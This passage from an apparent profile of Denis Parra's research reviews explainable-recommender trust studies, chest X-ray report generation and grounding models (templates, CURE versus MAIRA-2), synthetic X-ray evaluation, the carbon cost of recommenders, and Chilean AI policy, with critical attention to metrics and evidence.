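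For the art studies, Parra's team used a framework that Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues had developed for recommenders. It separates what the researchers changed (the recommender and the screen) from users' perceptions, actions, feelings about the experience and prior characteristics. The team then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how an effect might pass from one measurement to the next.

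In the first study's model, explanations increased understanding, understanding increased trust, and trust increased satisfaction. Neither the screen nor the recommender affected trust directly. The researchers suggest that people may trust only what they understand. But in the second study they treated trust as something people brought with them, and modeled it as affecting understanding. Participants answered the questions about trust and understanding in the same questionnaire, so we can't tell from the data which came first. The researchers also call the second model's fit "mediocre".

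Like the first Moodplay study, both art studies measured whether people felt they understood, but didn't test whether they actually did. A stricter study could ask participants to predict what the system would recommend next, or how it would respond if they removed a painting from their list. If an explanation was pleasant but didn't improve understanding, people who saw it should predict no better than people who didn't.

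Ivania Donoso-Guzmán, a co-author of both art papers, has continued to work on evaluation with Parra and Katrien Verbert. In 2023, they and Jeroen Ooge proposed a human-centred framework for evaluating explainable AI in general. In 2025, Donoso-Guzmán, Parra, Verbert and three other colleagues published a systematic review of user-centred evaluation of explainable AI in healthcare.

### Transparency and trust

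Andrés Páez, a philosopher at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, disputes a common assumption in AI guidelines, that transparent systems earn trust, in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático* (2025). He cites UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as an example, and argues that the evidence against the assumption is more extensive and more convincing than the evidence for it.

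A study of 350 users of automated news services found that transparency and explanations increased trust. Two studies of medical staff found the same, but the explanations also encouraged overconfidence in the system and made staff more inclined to see what they already believed. However, one team found that faithful explanations lowered trust in highly accurate classifiers, and another found that transparency could reduce trust in a text classifier, mainly when the classifier was right.

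Páez takes three reasons for such failures from Lena Kästner and colleagues. People may already trust the system as much as they can, they may be unable to understand or use the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a fault. The last reason might explain the low trust in the art study's bar chart. A buyer who learns that a painting was recommended for its brightness and saturation may reasonably conclude that the recommender is based on little knowledge of art.

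In that case the drop in trust is a success. The aim should be warranted trust, which rises when a system deserves it and falls when it doesn't. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right, and researchers try two explanations:

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
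| Explanation B | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |

Explanation A produces the most trust, but only because people accept more of the system's outputs, whether right or wrong. Explanation B is better because it helps them spot the mistakes. A would score higher than B on a questionnaire that measured only trust in the system.

The art study's results look a little more like B. Trust in the two recommenders differed by 5.6 points in the group without explanations, 13.2 in the group that saw similar paintings, and 22.3 in the group that saw the bar chart. Explanations may have helped people notice which recommender was better, but the 2020 article reports no significant interaction between the recommender and the screen, so the widening gap could be due to chance.

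Páez also separates cognitive trust, which rests on evidence that a system is reliable, from emotional trust, which rests on good feelings about it. A friendly interface with a plausible but false explanation can produce emotional trust without cognitive trust. He still thinks explainable AI is worth pursuing for ethical, legal and scientific reasons. But he cites evidence that explanations can increase the trust and understanding people report without improving their performance on tasks they do with the system's help. To find out whether an explanation works, researchers therefore have to check people's decisions as well as their opinions.

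## Medical AI, Spanish-language data and public statements in Chile

When Parra's group moved into medicine, it had to check whether an AI model's output was true, because a medical report is right or wrong about a patient, whereas people can judge a recommended painting by taste. Much of this work is on generating radiology reports.

A chest X-ray report has two main parts. The findings list the abnormalities that the radiologist sees or rules out, and the impression sums them up as a diagnosis. The group started with the findings because these depend mostly on what is visible in the image, while the impression may also depend on symptoms or earlier scans.

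### Why a fluent report can be wrong

Most systems at the time worked like automatic photo captioning. One neural network turned the image into numbers and another wrote the text word by word. Researchers then scored the text by how many words and phrases it shared with the radiologist's own report, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE-L. Pino, Parra and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates*, show what can go wrong with this. In their example, the radiologist wrote: "Heart size is mildly enlarged. Small right pneumothorax is seen." (A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.) They scored three possible reports:

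| Generated report | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax is seen. | 0.493 | 0.715 | 0 |
| The cardiac silhouette is enlarged. No pneumothorax. | 0.146 | 0.464 | 0.5 |
| Mild cardiomegaly. Pneumothorax on right lung. | 0.075 | 0.289 | 1 |

The first report gets both facts wrong but has the highest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores because it reuses the radiologist's phrasing. The third report is correct but has the lowest scores on both metrics.

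The last column comes from the CheXpert labeler, a program that identifies which of 13 abnormalities each report mentions. Precision is the share of the model's reported abnormalities that the radiologist also reported. Recall is the share of the radiologist's abnormalities that the model found. F1 combines the two, and 1 is a perfect score.

### Detecting first, then writing

The group's method, CNN-TRG, assembles reports from 26 sentences that the researchers wrote in advance, two for each of the 13 abnormalities, instead of using a neural network to write the text. An image classifier predicts whether each abnormality is present, and the system adds the matching sentence to the report, such as "No pleural effusion" or "Pleural effusion is seen".

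The team tested it on MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection with more than 220,000 reports. They compared it with giving every patient the same report describing a healthy patient, copying the report of the most similar X-ray, and training a network to write reports word by word.

| Method | BLEU | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same healthy report for everyone | 0.137 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.021 |
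| Report from the most similar X-ray | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.319 | 0.320 |
| Word-by-word network | 0.103 | 0.378 | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| Templates | 0.080 | 0.381 | 0.531 | 0.428 |

BLEU ranks these four in almost the reverse order of F1. On a second, smaller collection, the team raised the templates' BLEU score from 0.167 to 0.273 by using stock phrases like "The lungs are clear", without changing the clinical content.

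The templates have higher recall than the word-by-word network, so they miss fewer abnormalities, but their precision is about the same and still low. A radiologist would therefore have to check every positive finding.

The test also suits the method, because the CheXpert labeler both extracted the classifier's training labels from reports and scored the results. Neither the classifier nor the labeler covers severity or anything beyond the 13 abnormalities. In one of the paper's examples, the radiologist noted a mildly enlarged heart and a raised left diaphragm. The system reported the enlarged heart without "mildly" and had no sentence for the diaphragm. Pino and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that, to their knowledge, nobody had validated the clinical measures with expert clinicians.

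The method is more transparent than competing methods because each sentence comes from a single yes-or-no decision. A neural network still makes that decision. The researchers can add a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the decision, but a heatmap that highlights the heart doesn't prove that the network measured the heart's size.

In 2024 the group entered template systems in an international report-writing competition. In *iHealth-Chile-3&2 at RRG24*, Loch, Messina and colleagues (2024) call their best score "modest" and report that it ranked seventh. Their classifiers' results also repeatedly disagreed with the competition's clinical score. They suspect the scoring program missed some conditions that the templates stated. If so, clinical scores can depend on wording too.

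### CURE: tying the text to the image

Fixed sentences can't describe where a problem is or what it looks like. Newer models write their own sentences and mark the region of the X-ray that each phrase refers to, which researchers call grounding. A radiologist can then check the claim against the marked area.

A model can ground a claim in the right part of an image and still be wrong. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model, could find the left collarbone in an X-ray and then report a fracture that wasn't there. In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data in which radiologists mostly mark regions where something is wrong, so a model can learn to associate a marked region with disease. Pablo Messina, Parra's doctoral student, led the work during a remote internship at KAUST, a Saudi university. Parra is a co-author.

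CURE is a way of retraining an existing model, in this case Google's MedGemma. It adds exercises in which the model has to locate a named body part, describe it, or do both, and the correct descriptions include plenty of normal ones. It also gives the model more practice on whatever it does badly. After each stage, the system scores each data source $i$ on localisation and text:

$$s_i = \alpha \cdot \text{IoU}_i + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CXRFEScore}_i$$

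IoU, intersection over union, is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. CXRFEScore measures how closely the text matches the correct text in clinical meaning, and α sets the balance between the two measures. A source's error is $e_i = 1 - s_i$, and its share of the next stage's training is that error divided by the sum of all the errors. If three sources score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their errors are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and they get 20%, 33% and 47% of the training.

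CURE located body parts much better than MAIRA-2, with an average IoU of 0.60 against 0.25. To measure false findings, the team had both models describe six body parts, with 300 examples of each, and used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to compare the descriptions with the radiologists' reports.

| Body part | Invented abnormalities, MAIRA-2 | Invented abnormalities, CURE |
|---|---|---|
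| Left collarbone | 59.0% | 1.0% |
| Right collarbone | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| Spine | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| Left lung | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| Right lung | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Heart outline | 2.0% | 25.7% |
| Average | 26.5% | 8.8% |

The abstract gives the reduction as 18.6%, which doesn't match these averages. They fell by 17.7 percentage points, or about two thirds.

The improvement comes from the collarbones. Averaged over the other four body parts, CURE invented abnormalities more often than MAIRA-2 (12.7% against 9.3%), mainly because of the heart, where the rates were 26% and 2%. That is a big difference, although the paper describes MAIRA-2's advantage there as slight, and an enlarged heart is among the most basic things a chest X-ray can show. But CURE contradicted the radiologists less often overall, even without the collarbones (22.6% against 39.1%).

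Whole reports show a trade-off like the one with templates. The most thorough version of CURE found 78% of the abnormalities in the MIMIC-CXR test reports, while MAIRA-2 with grounding found 40%. But 44% of the abnormalities CURE reported were correct, compared with 64% for MAIRA-2. CURE might therefore be more useful for alerting radiologists to possible problems than for writing reports that nobody checks.

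It is also unclear how much it helped to reweight the training toward weak spots. When the team added CURE's components one at a time, the IoU for full reports on one dataset was 0.185 before reweighting and 0.180 with the version of reweighting they kept. It rose to 0.207 with an extra round of pre-training and to 0.265 after they tuned the training settings.

### The Spanish dataset

Under his current Fondecyt grant, which helped pay for CURE, Parra also promised a large public collection of chest X-rays with reports in Spanish. HAIVis argues that Spanish-speaking hospitals have fewer tools because most research and data in the field are in English. The plan was to work out an ethical way to collect and annotate the reports, have clinical experts validate them, and use them to adapt models trained on English.

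The project has produced methods, code and papers, but apparently has not yet released the dataset. Neither Parra's website, which has news up to June 2026, nor the group's news page, whose latest entry is from October 2025, lists a release. The grant runs until the end of 2026, so the dataset may still be released.

CURE's training data included PadChest-GR, which has reports in Spanish and English. That dataset comes from Spain, so it can't show whether a model works on Chilean patients or handles the way Chilean radiologists write. CURE's published tests don't measure report writing in Spanish.

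### Can radiologists spot a synthetic X-ray?

Data on rare conditions are also scarce in any language. Artificial X-rays could fill the gap if they are realistic and show the right condition. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) tested artificial X-rays on both criteria in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, with support from the same grant.

The team used 160 real X-rays and 320 synthetic ones. Half of the synthetic images came from a GAN, which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The other half came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. A radiologist with 13 years' experience and two residents judged the images.

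In the first task, the readers saw a real and a synthetic image side by side and had to pick the synthetic one. About 42% of the time, they said they couldn't tell. When they chose, they were right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Segal and colleagues had earlier tested a GAN in *Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2020). Radiologists picked the real image in 71% of pairs, though the test used only 20 pairs.

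The average doesn't show some weaknesses. Readers who made a choice correctly identified 80% of the diffusion images meant to show no lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), often because the image cut off part of the lungs. The residents mistook some real X-rays for fakes because they didn't recognise pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips.

The second task tested whether the images showed what they were supposed to. This table gives the share of images labelled with each condition in which the readers agreed that it was present:

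| Condition | Real | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 85% | 93% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lung | 70% | 61% | 83% |
| Partly collapsed lung | 48% | 40% | 92% |
| Lung opacity | 42% | 7% | 27% |

The diffusion model's 92% for partly collapsed lungs is less impressive than it looks, because readers also saw the condition in 78% of the images it made from a prompt asking for none. Even if such images looked realistic, a model trained on them would learn from wrong labels.

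Readers missed more than half of the opacities in real images too. The X-rays were only 256 pixels wide, far smaller than radiologists normally use, and readers couldn't adjust the contrast. That probably made fakes harder to spot as well, so the near-chance result may not hold in a hospital. Schuit and colleagues conclude that generating realistic chest X-rays remains an unsolved problem.

### The carbon cost of recommendations

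Parra has also continued to work on recommender systems. In *14 Kg of CO2*, Plaza Carrasco, Gil and Parra Santander (2025) compared the accuracy of recommendation software with its carbon emissions. They presented the work at a workshop in Bari, Italy, on 18 October 2024 (*Green Recommender-Systems at ACM RecSys 2024*, 2024).

They studied session-based recommendation, in which an online shop predicts what a visitor will click next from their earlier clicks. They used GRU4Rec, a neural network that processes the clicks in order and keeps a running memory of them. The team ran the original GRU4Rec and five unofficial versions, written by other programmers with different software tools, on five public shopping datasets.

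Emissions depended heavily on the version used, and the optimised versions recommended just as well. Dataset size and the loss function (the formula for the error that training tries to reduce) also strongly affected emissions but did not significantly affect accuracy. A company could therefore switch to optimised code for the same algorithm and cut emissions without giving its customers worse recommendations.

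Spillo, Musto and Semeraro (2026) compared 14 algorithms in *Balancing carbon footprint and algorithm performance in recommender systems* and found that simpler ones often achieved competitive accuracy with much lower emissions. Exhaustive tuning could greatly increase emissions for little gain.

### What Parra has said in public

Parra's fullest public statements are two essays in *Bits de Ciencia*, a computing magazine from the Universidad de Chile. In the first, written after the September 2016 recommender systems conference, he argues that judging recommenders by prediction error alone does harm. He credits the Netflix Prize with drawing engineers to the field but says it concentrated research on films and on one kind of test. He says other products need other methods because people happily replay a song but would tire of a service that kept recommending the same film.

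He ends the essay by arguing that recommenders should give people inclusive access to information, because filter bubbles could damage society by reinforcing existing opinions and biases. His football-news example shows that this mechanism is plausible, but his only source on filter bubbles is a TED talk by Eli Pariser. The essay has no data on how often filter bubbles form or how much they change people's views.

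In the second essay, on deep learning and written around 2020 or 2021, Parra worries that large companies have the best hardware for training ever-larger models. This makes research harder for universities, where people have more freedom to study questions that industry neglects. He sees a partial solution in transfer learning, in which a company or other large organisation pays for the initial training and others adapt the model cheaply. CURE later used this approach, adapting Google's model with at most 225,000 training examples.

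He also says that explanation methods must improve for recommenders to be used in medicine, finance or security, and that recommendations should be fair to users and to the people whose work is recommended. His example is a book site that recommends male, female and LGBTQ writers with equal probability. This standard is clear, but it could conflict with personalization when a reader has a strong preference, and he doesn't say in the essay which should take priority.

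His other public appearances are less well documented. Pino and colleagues said on slides for a 2021 workshop that report generation should make radiologists more efficient and effective and does not mean replacing them. They cited the workload, which in the United States had reached about 800 million scans a year by 2016. The newspaper *El Mercurio* interviewed Parra about AI in schools, according to an undated DCC UC notice, *Denis Parra comments on the potential of Artificial Intelligence*, which doesn't include his answers. HAIVis lists a talk on AI and medical imaging at the INFONOR conference in September 2025 and a Chile–Japan academic forum in Kyoto that October, but only by title.

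### Chile's AI policy and other voices at CENIA

Chile adopted a national AI policy in 2021 and in April 2024 approved an update that runs to 2031. *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación, 2025) calls for AI that serves people and that humans can properly control and monitor. Under its explainability principle, systems should tell users how they reached their results and what their limits are. Taken literally, this goes further than a justification like Amazon's. According to the policy, Chile also lacks its own high-performance computing for AI, a gap similar to the one Parra described for universities.

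Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director and a co-author of CURE, also discussed computing in a television interview on 24 December 2025. TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA* lists computing power, data, adoption and transparency among the challenges he discussed, and quotes him as saying that using AI "de forma virtuosa" (in a virtuous way) is a challenge. CENIA is an editorial partner of the series.

In September 2026, CENIA's manager, Rodrigo Durán, told *La Tercera* that AI carries no risk in itself and that the threat comes from people using it irresponsibly (Ferraro, *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*, 2026). But a radiology model can report a fracture that isn't there even when no one means harm, and blaming only the user would then overlook the developer's responsibility.

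These are Soto's and Durán's views, not Parra's. In his statements on record, Parra takes no position on how governments should regulate AI, whether it could cause a catastrophe, or how people could keep control of much more advanced systems. His research on user control concerns sliders and filters in recommender systems, so it doesn't show what he thinks about those questions.
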